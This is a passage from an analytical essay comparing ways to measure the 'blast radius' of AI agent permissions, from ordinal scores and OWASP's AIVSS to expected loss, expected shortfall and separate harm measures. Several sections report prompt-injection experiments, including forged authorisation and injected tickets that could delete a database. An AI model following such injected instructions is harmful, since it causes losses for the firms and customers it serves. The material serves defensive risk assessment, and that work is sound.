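To score a whole permission set, one can take the highest score of anything in it, which fits the idea of a worst case. Muruaga's example ratings cover most of what the support assistant can do. The agent in Set B can read only 200 customers' files a day, so suppose its customer records have a scope of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Suppose also that capped refunds and emails to staff score too low to matter.

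| Set | Highest score, default weights | Highest score, privacy weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 (database) | 0.86 (customer records) |
| B | 0.78 (external email) | 0.78 (customer records) |
| C | 0.72 (customer records) | 0.86 (customer records) |

B ranks as more dangerous than C with the default weights, but less dangerous with the privacy weights. The score gives a definite ranking in both cases, but the firm's choice of weights determines the order.

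The privacy weights also produce a tie between A and C. Customer records have the highest score in both sets, so the agent's ability to delete the production database under A doesn't affect the result. Adding up the scores of all the permissions would break the tie, since A includes everything in C and more. But adding causes a different problem when an agent has many tools.

### How tool counts can swamp a score

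Narayanan and Nagaraj, who study agents in banks, show what goes wrong with a simple sum. They rate an agent's impact I from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for writing directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. They rate its autonomy A from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool then gets a weight according to what it can do:

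| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1.0 |
| Makes changes that can be reversed | 2.5 |
| Makes changes that can't be reversed | 5.0 |

The simplest score is

R = I × A + the sum of the tool weights.

The formula rates an indexer that reads from 60 external sources as more dangerous than an agent that makes wire transfers with no human review. The indexer has the lowest ratings for impact and autonomy, so it scores 1 × 1 + 60 × 1.0 = 61. The wire transfer agent has the highest ratings for both and one irreversible tool, so it scores 10 × 5 + 5 = 55.

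Narayanan and Nagaraj replace the sum with

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T,

where T is the sum of the tool weights or 20, whichever is smaller. The indexer now scores 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 and the wire-transfer agent 30 + 2 = 32. Their own test case is AG-17, the indexer with 60 internal read-only tools, whose score falls from 32 to 9.2.

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, which gets the strictest checks. Those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that a large number of tools can never raise an agent's tier, because tools can add at most 8 points. That is true of an agent whose other ratings are very low, but not in general. For example, an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 without tools and is in Tier 3. Sixteen tools for reading internal data add 3.2 points, which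 raises its score to 15.8 and moves it to Tier 2.

The cap also hides differences between dangerous agents. Four irreversible tools are enough to reach the maximum of 20 points, as are twenty external data feeds. An agent with forty irreversible tools gets no more points for them than an agent with four. The impact rating is supposed to capture the difference, so the result depends largely on the judgement of the business manager who assigns it and the chief risk officer who countersigns it.

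The score also depends on how developers package the tools. If they merge three irreversible tools into one general finance tool, the sum of the weights falls from 15 to 5, although the agent can do the same things as before.

### The weighted attack surface

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, avoid the problem of the harmless indexer by giving read-only tools no weight. They add up the risk of every tool an agent can see at a given moment and call the total the agent's weighted attack surface. A read-only tool counts 0, one that makes reversible changes counts 1, and one whose effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or that can transfer money, counts 4.

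They say they chose 4 because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 is enough. They also say the exact value doesn't matter to their method, but it changes the score. With all the tools in their benchmark visible, the score is 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium-risk ones. If high-risk tools counted 3, the same agent would score 72.

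A score that gives read-only tools no weight ignores how much data an agent can read. Suppose that disabling a staff account counts as medium, because someone can re-enable it, and that refunds, email and deleting the database all count as high. Set A then scores 13, set B scores 8 and set C scores 4. C's 4 points all come from its permission to email staff, and its access to all 50,000 customer files adds nothing. B's daily limit on refunds doesn't affect its score either.

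Iyer and Babu designed the measure for a program that selects which tools to show an agent at each step of a task. The program searches for the route to the goal that minimises the number of steps plus a risk penalty, which is λ times the combined risk of the route's tools. It then shows the agent the next tool on that route, but withholds a tool that can do damage until a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, an assistant that has to answer an email doesn't see the tool for sending one until a check has confirmed the recipient.

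The experiment compared this program with simpler ways of choosing tools, on 182 tasks and 240 attempted prompt injections. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed an injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool.

| Tools shown to the agent | Weighted attack surface | Successful injections | Tasks completed | Needed tool visible | Over-blocked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
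| All 100 | 95.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The 10 that best match the request | 7.77 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| All that could run at that point | 4.74 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Next on the shortest route | 0.45 | 25% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Next on the route, with authorisation, λ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0% | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| Next on the route, with authorisation, λ = 2 | 0.34 | 0% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

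The last two columns show whether a low score came from withholding tools the agent needed. The first gives the share of steps at which the agent could see the tool it needed next. The second gives the share of over-blocked tasks, meaning the share of tasks requiring a risky tool that failed because the agent never saw that tool.

The setting with the lowest score in the table, λ = 0.5, fails half of those tasks. Its penalty is too small to make the program avoid a risky shortcut. The program picks the shortcut, then withholds the tool because nobody has authorised it. At λ = 2, the program takes a longer route that it can complete. A firm that compared the two settings only by their attack surface would choose λ = 0.5, even though it completes fewer tasks.

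The score also predicted attack success poorly. Showing the agent only the ten best-matching tools cut the weighted attack surface by 92%, yet every injection still succeeded because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible. The authorisation check stopped the injections, not the weights, because with the check in place none succeeded at any value of λ that Iyer and Babu tried.

They repeated the comparison between the shortest route and the authorised route at λ = 2 with seven commercial and open language models, and got the same 25% and 0% for each. The 25% reflects the test's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks used for injections contained a dangerous shortcut. When they let the injected text forge the authorisation, the rate under their own program also rose to 25%. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that they wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves and haven't yet tried an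 independent benchmark.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a shared standard called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. The latest release appears to be version 0.8, which Ken Huang announced on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

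AIVSS scores a particular flaw in an agent rather than a permission set. It starts from the flaw's rating in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the software industry's usual scale of severity from 0 to 10. It then adds points for the features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × threat) × mitigation

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. One rating covers the breadth and privilege of the agent's tools, and others cover its autonomy, its memory, how much its behaviour varies and whether it can modify itself. The threat factor is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to do so, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores of 9 or more are critical, 7 to 8.9 high, 4 to 6.9 medium, and below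 4 low.

Suppose the support assistant has a flaw with a CVSS rating of 6, a known exploit and no safeguards, and that the nine ratings besides the one for tools total 4.5. Set A has broad and powerful tools, so its rating for tools is 1 and F is 5.5. Its score is 6 + 4 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 8.1. Sets B and C both have a restricted mix of read and write access, which is rated 0.5, so both score 7.9. A's ability to delete the company's database adds 0.2 points, and all three sets are in the high band.

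In practice, the difference should be larger, because OWASP wants the CVSS rating to reflect the damage a compromised agent could do to every other system it can reach. But this means that most of the information about blast radius comes from the CVSS rating, and the assessor has to work out the agent's reach before using the formula.

The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. Multiplying by 0.67 lowers the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so a flaw with strong safeguards cannot rank above medium, however much damage it could do. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that the project reached by consensus and plans to adjust as organisations report their experience.

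The breakdown of a score can still be useful. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw has a CVSS rating of 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1. Most of the danger comes from what the agent can do, so OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools or autonomy instead of concentrating on fixing the flaw.

### Whether the arithmetic means anything

OWASP warns that its scores are not interval data, meaning that equal differences between scores don't represent equal differences in harm. Going from 5 to 6 may add much less harm than going from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. This advice is sensible, but the formula itself averages ten ratings when it divides F by ten. Nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 0.5 means the same for memory as for tools.

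The objection predates AI agents. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox examined the tables that many organisations use to turn ratings of frequency and severity into a priority, and found little research on whether they improve decisions. By his account, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and may give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) relays similar criticism from Douglas Hubbard, who writes on risk measurement. Hubbard also considers weighted scores flawed, even though many professional standards endorse them.

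Ratings on an ordinal scale only put things in order, so one could replace the numbers with any others in the same order. But doing so can change which agent ranks higher when the ratings are multiplied. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's system, an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2 gets 20 for the two combined, and an agent with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 gets 24. If they had numbered their five levels of autonomy from 3 to 7 instead of from 1 to 5, the products would be 40 and 36, and the first agent would rank higher even though neither agent had changed.

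Muruaga's budget requires an even stronger assumption about its scores, because it adds them up across actions. If each action uses up the score of the resource it touches, an agent with a ceiling of 1.0 can edit seven calendar entries, at 0.14 each, but not an eighth. The same agent can start its session by altering the production database, which has a score of 0.88. If it edits one calendar entry first, only 0.86 remains and it can no longer alter the database. Ranking the database above a calendar entry is surely right, but adding up the scores also makes altering the database equivalent to editing about six calendar entries, which no firm would accept.

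People who defend rough scores mostly make modest claims for them. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He still finds that they bring some consistency to setting priorities and draw attention to the highest risks, and that discussing the ratings is sometimes more useful than the ratings themselves.

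This is a good defence when the score only decides which cases people look at first. Narayanan and Nagaraj use their tiers to decide how thoroughly to test an agent. A Tier 1 agent has to pass prompt injection tests and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning, while a Tier 3 agent needs only a check of its outputs. If a harmless agent is placed in Tier 1, the bank does some unnecessary testing. Placing a dangerous agent in Tier 3 is a more serious mistake, but the bank can make it less likely by lowering the thresholds. The bank doesn't need to know whether an agent with a score of 30 is twice as dangerous as one with a score of 15.

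The defence is weaker for a budget, where software adds the scores together and nobody reviews the result. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal ratings with measured quantities and probability distributions. Dollar amounts can at least be added, since two losses of $500 make a loss of $1,000. But the firm would then have to work out how much losing its production database would cost.

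## The view that blast radius should be stated as a loss

To state blast radius as a loss, a firm estimates what the damage would cost. For a deleted database, the estimate would include the cost of rebuilding the records, the sales lost in the meantime and any compensation owed to customers. This takes more work than assigning a score, but the firm can compare the result with other sums of money.

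### What a firm can do with a loss figure

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that a firm should automate a task when the expected benefit exceeds the combined cost of insurance, controls and the remaining risk. Suppose an assistant would save a firm $200,000 a year, insurance would cost $50,000 and controls would cost $60,000. The firm should go ahead only if it values the remaining risk at less than $90,000. A blast radius score of 0.88 would not help with this calculation because it isn't an amount of money.

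The same reasoning applies to single actions. Xu and colleagues' rule is that human review is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is at least as large as its cost. For example, suppose that 2% of refunds are mistaken, and that a manager who checks one spends $4 worth of time and always catches a mistake. Checking a $40 refund prevents 80 cents of loss on average, so it isn't worthwhile, but checking a $500 refund is, because it prevents $10 on average.

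Xu and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on 1,000 real records of coding agents and compared it with a panel of AI reviewers. Both reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses to about $3,100, but the rule required review in 18.8% of cases and the panel in 51.3%. The dollar figures come from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims for agents. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports their labelling rules and not the size of the losses.

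A loss figure also lets a firm talk to insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium that multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. (The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) Exposure here means how much the firm uses the agent, so the agent's reach affects the price mainly through severity. The researchers want insurers to reward good safeguards, as cyber insurers already do with discounts of up to 25%. A firm might then pay less after removing a dangerous permission.

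A premium is still a poor measure of blast radius, because policies have limits. If losing the database would cost $25 million and the policy pays at most $5 million, the firm bears the other $20 million. If the loss were $50 million, the insurer would still pay $5 million, so it would have no reason to charge more.

### The expected-harm formula

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would fail to recover, and the amount owed at the time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents:

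expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

They work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their paper, from August 2026, is preliminary and gives only their own views. Blast radius in this formula corresponds to the amount owed, so it means only the exposure, such as a number of records or dollars, and not the worst harm. Severity depends on whether anyone can undo the damage:

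severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

ψ is the equivalent of a bank's recovery rate on bad loans. The following example applies the formula to set B, with assumed figures for everything except the limits in the permission set.

| | Refunds | Customer files |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful action | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Blast radius | $5,000 | 200 files |
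| Magnitude | $1 for each dollar paid | $100 for each file |
| Chance of detection in time | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of repair once detected | 75% | 0% |
| ψ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected harm | $190 | $1,900 |

The firm's monitoring is equally good in both cases, but it doesn't reduce the harm from leaked files, because nobody can recall them.

The 9.5% comes from 1 − (1 − h)^T, where the chance of harm at each step, h, is one in a thousand and the number of steps, T, is 100. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action slightly less than doubles, because the formula counts a run once even if harm occurs in both halves. The expected number of harmful actions exactly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. For harms that accumulate, such as mistaken refunds, the expected number is more useful than the chance of at least one.

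The formula gives a true average only if blast radius means the typical exposure of a harmful action. A firm that uses the largest exposure will calculate an expected harm of $475,000 for set C's 50,000 files, which assumes that every harmful action leaks every file. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the exposure under attack, which includes dormant permissions that an attacker could activate.

Multiplying the average chance of harm by its average cost can also make expected harm look too small. Suppose an agent is under attack in one session out of ten. In ordinary sessions, it has a 1% chance of doing harm that costs $100. Under attack, it has a 50% chance of doing harm that costs $10,000. Across all sessions, the average chance is 5.9% and the average cost is $1,090, which gives an expected loss of about $64 per session. The actual expected loss is about $501, because harm is both more likely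 and more expensive when the agent is under attack.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated this effect with 500,000 sessions, of which 3% were under attack. During an attack, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recovery rate fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew 2.5 times. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the dollar amounts don't describe any real agent, but multiplying the averages should underestimate the loss wherever an attack worsens all three factors.

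An insurer could make this mistake. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating probability from tests under ordinary conditions, because past claims would quickly go out of date. They would estimate severity partly by red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do damage. Multiplying the two estimates would combine how often an agent fails in normal use with how badly it fails under attack. They also expect red teaming to show the upper limit of severity, but a better attacker might do more damage than the testers did.

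### Whether likelihood should count

Expected harm and the worst case can rank two permissions in opposite orders. Suppose deleting the production database would cost $25 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year. Suppose the agent also has a 6 in 10 chance of wrongly paying out $5,000 in refunds, the daily limit under set B. The expected harm is $2,500 for the database and $3,000 for the refunds. A firm that goes by expected harm would tighten refunds first, while a firm that goes by the worst case would worry about the database, because its possible loss is 5,000 times as large.

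These odds are invented, and a real firm might struggle to find better ones. If the true chance of losing the database were 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $25,000, and that loss would rank far above the refunds. Five years without an incident would be almost equally likely under either estimate, so the firm couldn't tell from its own records which was right.

People who would leave likelihood out altogether can also argue that attackers choose when to act and aren't bound by past rates. Attackers look for valuable targets, so the size of a possible loss can raise its probability, whereas a building doesn't catch fire more often because its contents are valuable. If attackers learn that one support ticket can destroy a database worth $25 million, they can threaten to do it and demand a ransom.

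A small probability can also be misleading when an agent runs very often. Nagaraj and Lee consider a limit of one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions. With a million sessions a year, this limit would allow 1,000 catastrophes a year. In their simulation, human review of the agent's actions could reduce this to about 660 but no lower.

Using the worst case alone is a problem because almost any useful tool has a terrible one. An agent that can email customers could send one of them dangerous instructions for using a product. An agent that can edit the firm's website could replace the bank details on it with a thief's. If the firm rates each tool by the worst outcome anyone can imagine, most tools will score near the maximum, and their order will depend largely on who imagined the outcomes.

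The worst case also stays the same when harm becomes rarer. A filter that stops 99% of hostile tickets cuts the expected loss from them by about 99%, assuming the tickets it misses are no more harmful than the ones it stops. But a ticket that gets through could still do as much damage as before, so a firm that looked only at the worst case would never pay for the filter.

Nagaraj and Lee also assume an attacker, but theirs picks the attack that does the most harm after a deduction for the effort, skill and risk of detection involved. They assume the firm chooses its safeguards with this in mind, so it may need to prepare for an attack less extreme than the worst one imaginable. In their simulation, a moderate attack on several fronts at once exceeded every limit the firm had set, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. The firm has to guess the size of the deduction, but may find that easier than guessing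 how often the attacker will strike.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5% of years. It is a compromise between the average and the worst case.

Take sets B and C as an example, and suppose again that each leaked file costs the firm $100. On B's worst day, the agent leaks 200 files and pays out $5,000 in refunds before somebody stops it, for a total loss of $25,000. In C's worst case, the agent emails all 50,000 files to staff and the files leak from someone's mailbox, at a cost of $5 million. Assume that in a given year B's loss has a 1 in 5 chance of happening and C's has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and that neither happens twice.

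| Average loss over | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|
| All years (expected loss) | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| The worst 20% of years | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| The worst 5% of years | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| The worst 1% of years | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| The worst case alone | $25,000 | $5,000,000 |

The worst 5% of 2,000 years is 100 years. For C, one of those years has the $5 million loss and the others have none, so the average loss is $50,000 a year. B ranks as more dangerous than C if the firm averages over more than the worst 10% of years, and as less dangerous if the firm averages over a smaller share. The firm still has to choose the cut-off, but managers can discuss "the worst year in twenty" more easily than a weight of 0.4.

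Set A's worst case is at least $25 million, the assumed cost of losing the database.

The price of a leaked file matters as much as the cut-off. At $1 per file instead of $100, C's average over the worst 5% of years falls to $500 and B's to $5,200, so B ranks as more dangerous. Some people prefer to measure each kind of harm separately, because they think different kinds have no common unit and so no price would be right.

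Banks also use value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed in only a small share of cases. At the 5% level, C's value at risk is zero, because more than 95% of years pass without a loss. Nagaraj and Lee got a similar result in a simulation where irreversible payments typically cost $80,000. As they added safeguards, value at risk at the 1% level fell below the firm's limit of $2,500. Expected shortfall at the same level never did, because these payments still happened, though too rarely to affect value at risk. They conclude that the firm would have to make such payments impossible for the agent.

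Xu and colleagues build expected shortfall into the price of insurance:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × expected shortfall

The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, θ is the insurer's ordinary margin, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for rare, large losses. With θ at 0 and λ at 0.3, B would cost $12,500 to insure and C would cost $17,500, although C's expected loss is half of B's. In their simulated market, charging fully for expected shortfall (λ = 1) raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance at those prices.

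### Deciding which safeguards to count

Property insurers define different worst cases according to which safeguards they assume will fail. To estimate the maximum foreseeable loss from a fire, they usually assume that the sprinklers don't work and the fire brigade comes late, so only fire walls or open space stop the flames. For other estimates, they assume that more safeguards work, though insurers don't all use the same terms for these estimates.

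A firm could treat an agent's safeguards in the same way. A filter for hostile tickets is like a sprinkler, which usually works but may fail when it is needed. A refund limit enforced by the payment system is more like a fire wall. When estimating the maximum foreseeable loss from refunds under set B, the firm would therefore count on the $5,000 limit but not the filter. The estimate would also exclude absurd coincidences, which partly answers the complaint that every tool has a terrible worst case. Somebody still has to decide what is foreseeable, and people have much less experience with agents than with fires.

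Insurers also have to decide what counts as one loss. Many policies have clauses that group related losses, and Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The same question arises when an agent issues a thousand mistaken refunds of $500 overnight. Suppose the firm's policy covers everything above the first $1,000 of each loss, up to $1 million. The insurer pays nothing if each refund is a separate loss, but $499,000 if they are all one loss. Trout and colleagues suggest specifying in the policy which failures count as one loss, such as similar errors caused by one bad dataset.

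Security analysts often use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which expresses risk in money but uses ranges instead of single guesses. They estimate how often attackers will try something, how many attempts will succeed, and what a success would cost, including later costs such as fines. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from these ranges and calculates the chance of losing more than a given amount in a year.

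For set B, the analysts might expect between 50 and 500 hostile tickets a year, and between 0.1% and 2% of them to succeed. That range allows for anything from one successful attack in twenty years to ten a year, and the analysts would still have to estimate the cost. With FAIR, managers can see how uncertain the answer is, which they couldn't see from a single figure, but the method can't make up for the missing data.

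### Limiting rare losses while the agent runs

Software can also use loss estimates to control an agent directly. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that prices every action with outside effects before the agent carries it out. The price depends on how much riskier the action is than a safe default agreed in advance. Each action uses up part of a reserve, and when the reserve can't cover the next one, the software can substitute a safer action or refer the decision to a person. In a companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen calls the price a "risk toll". The scheme resembles Muruaga's budget, but adding up prices makes more sense than adding up ratings, provided the prices are roughly right.

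Pan, Tian and colleagues built and tested a program that limits an agent's worst outcomes instead of the average (*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, 2026). After the agent chooses an action, the program generates 200 possible outputs and scores the loss from each. It averages the 11 highest scores, roughly the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest. If this average fits within what remains of the loss budget for the whole task, the agent goes ahead. If it doesn't, the program returns the agent to its previous state and makes it choose a different action. After a few failed attempts, the program ends the task with a safe reply.

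The costs are in points rather than dollars, and they come from fixed rules combined with a language model's judgement. Suppose the support assistant has a tool called "send_email". The rules class it as critical because its name contains two words from a list of danger signs, which gives it 12 points. They multiply this by 1.8 for sending over a network and by another 1.8 for an outside address. An ordinary reply to a customer therefore gets about 39 points before the language model adjusts the score, and the budget for the whole task is 20.

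Pan and colleagues tested the program with four language models. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded when the instructions were in the user's request (direct) and when they were in material the agent read (indirect). It also gives the results when the researchers removed parts of the method.

| Version | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
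| Full method | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Average of all outcomes instead of the worst | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No shared budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

Averaging all outcomes removed nearly all of the benefit, which supports looking at the worst ones. Agents completed 63.6% of ordinary tasks with the full method and 61.8% without any defence. The full method needed 2.34 times as much computing, and almost half of the direct attacks still succeeded.

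Another of their comparisons is harder to explain. When they removed the extra weight on the highest scores, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 45.2% to 62.5%. But the weights on the 11 scores differ by only about 5%, so removing the extra weight should have changed the average very little. The test may have altered something else as well.

Pan and colleagues also report that their program wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless cases in one test, fewer than any rival. That figure is exactly the share of tasks the agent didn't complete, and an agent with no defence scores 43.3% by the same measure. The 36.7% therefore includes ordinary failures and doesn't measure how often the program blocked something harmless.

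The method is also likely to miss very rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening will appear in only about 2% of batches of 200. Because the outputs come from the agent itself, they show what it tends to do in its current situation, which may be much less harmful than what its permissions allow.

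## The view that each kind of harm needs its own measure

A loss figure can rank sets B and C, but the ranking depends on the price the firm puts on a leaked file. Some people conclude that the firm shouldn't price the file. They would describe blast radius with a separate measure for each kind of harm, such as dollars for payments, records for data, and hours for outages.

A list is harder to use than a single number, because one agent can be worse on some items and better on others. But with a list, the firm doesn't have to decide how many dollars of mistaken refunds are as bad as one leaked file.

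### The argument that harms have no common unit

Nagaraj and Lee start with banks, which set aside capital to cover losses on their loans. This works because all the losses are in the same unit, one reserve can cover any of them, and later income can make up for earlier losses. They argue that none of this holds for agents. In a single session, an agent might leak passwords, pay the wrong person and break a regulation, and they see "no defensible exchange rate" between an exposed record, a dollar and a compliance breach. A firm that picks a rate anyway is making a value judgement that appears in its calculation only as a constant.

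Safeguards aren't interchangeable either. A manager who checks refunds can stop a mistaken payment, but more time spent checking refunds won't retrieve a leaked file. A firm can therefore spend a lot on safeguards and still have almost no protection against one kind of harm.

The argument against a common unit is most convincing for harm to people outside the firm. People often convert harms into money. Courts award compensation for breaches of privacy, for example, and insurers pay claims for them. A price of $100 could be a reasonable estimate of what a leaked file costs the firm, but it leaves out any harm to the customer that the firm never pays for. Someone hiding from a violent former partner could lose far more from a leaked address than someone whose address is in the phone book, even if both receive the same compensation.

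European regulators convert some harms into money but not others. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) determines which computer incidents banks and other financial firms must report as major. Firms add up certain costs in euros, including stolen funds, overtime, compensation, lost revenue and legal advice. This total is one of six criteria. The others are the clients and transactions affected, damage to reputation, duration, spread across countries, and data losses. Each criterion has its own threshold, and firms never convert one into another.

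Managers also tend to ask about each harm separately. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact*, a trade-press article from July 2026, describes a hypothetical incident with an agent in a finance department. The employee who set up the agent has left, but its access is still active, so it can keep reading suppliers' bank details and contract terms. The chief executive calls to ask whether money moved and whether financial data leaked, and a single score would not answer either question.

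### A set of acceptable safeguards

Instead of a risk number, Nagaraj and Lee calculate a set of acceptable safeguards. The firm first lists the kinds of harm, each in its own unit. In their example, these are dollars lost, an index of data exposure and an index of compliance breaches. The firm then sets a limit for each kind, and another for the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Finally, it goes through the possible combinations of safeguards and estimates how much harm would remain under each. The measure is the set of combinations that keep every kind of harm within its limit:

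ρ(X) = { m : X(m) ∈ 𝒜 }

X is the harm without safeguards, m is a combination of safeguards, X(m) is the harm that remains, and 𝒜 contains all the outcomes the firm would accept.

In one simulation, an agent had two safeguards, human review and reversibility (undoing actions and restricting the agent's reach), each set at a level from 0 to 3. About 53% of the combinations were acceptable. None was acceptable with review below about 1.0, even at the highest level of reversibility, because the agent could make payments that nobody could undo. With an attacker 1.5 times as strong, the acceptable share fell to 38%. A single risk number could show that one combination fails, but not that more reversibility would never fix it.

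The 53% depended on measuring financial harm by value at risk. Under expected shortfall, no combination passed. That result is still useful, because it shows that the firm should change what the agent can do instead of buying more of the same safeguards.

A firm can sometimes find this out without a simulation. Suppose each irreversible payment loses at least $50,000, and 0.59% of sessions include one. Those sessions are enough to fill 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or $29,500, which is above the example's limit of $2,500. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumes reviewers never catch such a payment. If reviewers caught a share q of them, the figure would fall to (1 − q) × $29,500, which is within the limit only if q is above about 91.5%.

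They then added a third safeguard, which makes irreversible payments impossible for the agent. The set was no longer empty, and they picked the cheapest combination in it, which blocks 99.1% of irreversible payments and costs 8.88 units. Their method ends with a single number, but that number adds up the costs of the safeguards, not the harms, and a firm pays those costs in money anyway. The costs and harms in all these examples are illustrative.

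To use this method, or any other that keeps different kinds of harm separate, a firm needs a unit for each one. For an agent with office permissions, the main kinds are harm to accounts, data, money, communications and infrastructure.

### Accounts

For accounts, the firm should count the identities the agent can change and check whether any change could give someone further access. Under set A, the agent can disable all 400 staff accounts, which would stop everyone from working until an administrator restored them. If the 400 include every administrator's account, there may be nobody left who can restore them. The firm could prevent this by keeping an emergency administrator account that the agent can't change.

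The power to grant access can matter more than the number of accounts an agent can change. An agent that adds one account to the administrators' group changes only that account, but whoever controls it can then open everything.

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US standards agency NIST, rates the possible effect of a security failure as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). A footnote requires agencies to protect password files and cryptographic keys as strictly as the most sensitive information on the system. By the same reasoning, a firm should rate an agent's power to grant access as highly as the most sensitive thing the agent could give access to.

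Some permissions affect accounts even though they seem to cover only something else, such as email. In Shi and colleagues' example of a mailbox that receives password reset links, the firm should count the accounts whose passwords can be reset through those links, as well as the emails. None of the three permission sets includes a mailbox.

### Data

For data, the firm should count records by sensitivity, and count separately those that an agent can read, alter or disclose. For each type of information, NIST separately rates the potential harm from unauthorised disclosure, from alteration or destruction, and from loss of access. One of its examples is a power plant that supplies a large military installation. Disclosing the plant's sensor data would do no harm, but altering the data or cutting off access to it could be catastrophic. The ratings are therefore "not applicable", high and high,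 a difference that an average would hide.

The European Commission adds authenticity, meaning whether people can still trust the source of the data. An agent that writes notes in customers' files under an employee's name could damage authenticity without deleting or leaking anything.

Reading needs its own count because an agent can often read records without being able to pass them on. Under set C, the agent can read all 50,000 files but can email only staff. The files might still be able to leave the firm by another route, depending on how the agent's permissions combine.

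NIST's levels describe how sensitive a type of information is, not how many records there are, so a firm has to count the records at each level. It can often compare these counts without deciding how much worse a moderate record is than a low one. For example, if one agent can read 300 moderate records and 100 low ones, and another can read 200 moderate records and 150 low ones, the first has the larger blast radius because it can read 100 more moderate records and only 50 fewer low ones.

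| Files within reach | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or higher | 300 | 200 |
| Rated low or higher | 400 | 350 |

The first agent has the higher count in both rows. If a low file has a value of v and a moderate file has a value of w, the total for each agent is

v × (files rated low or higher) + (w − v) × (files rated moderate or higher).

The first agent's total is higher as long as v is positive and w is at least as large as v. The firm only has to agree that a moderate file is at least as sensitive as a low one.

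The levels aren't comparable across organisations. The definition of high includes "major financial loss", and a loss that would ruin a small charity might be minor for a bank. A firm can use the levels to compare its own agents, but its ratings may not match another firm's.

### Money

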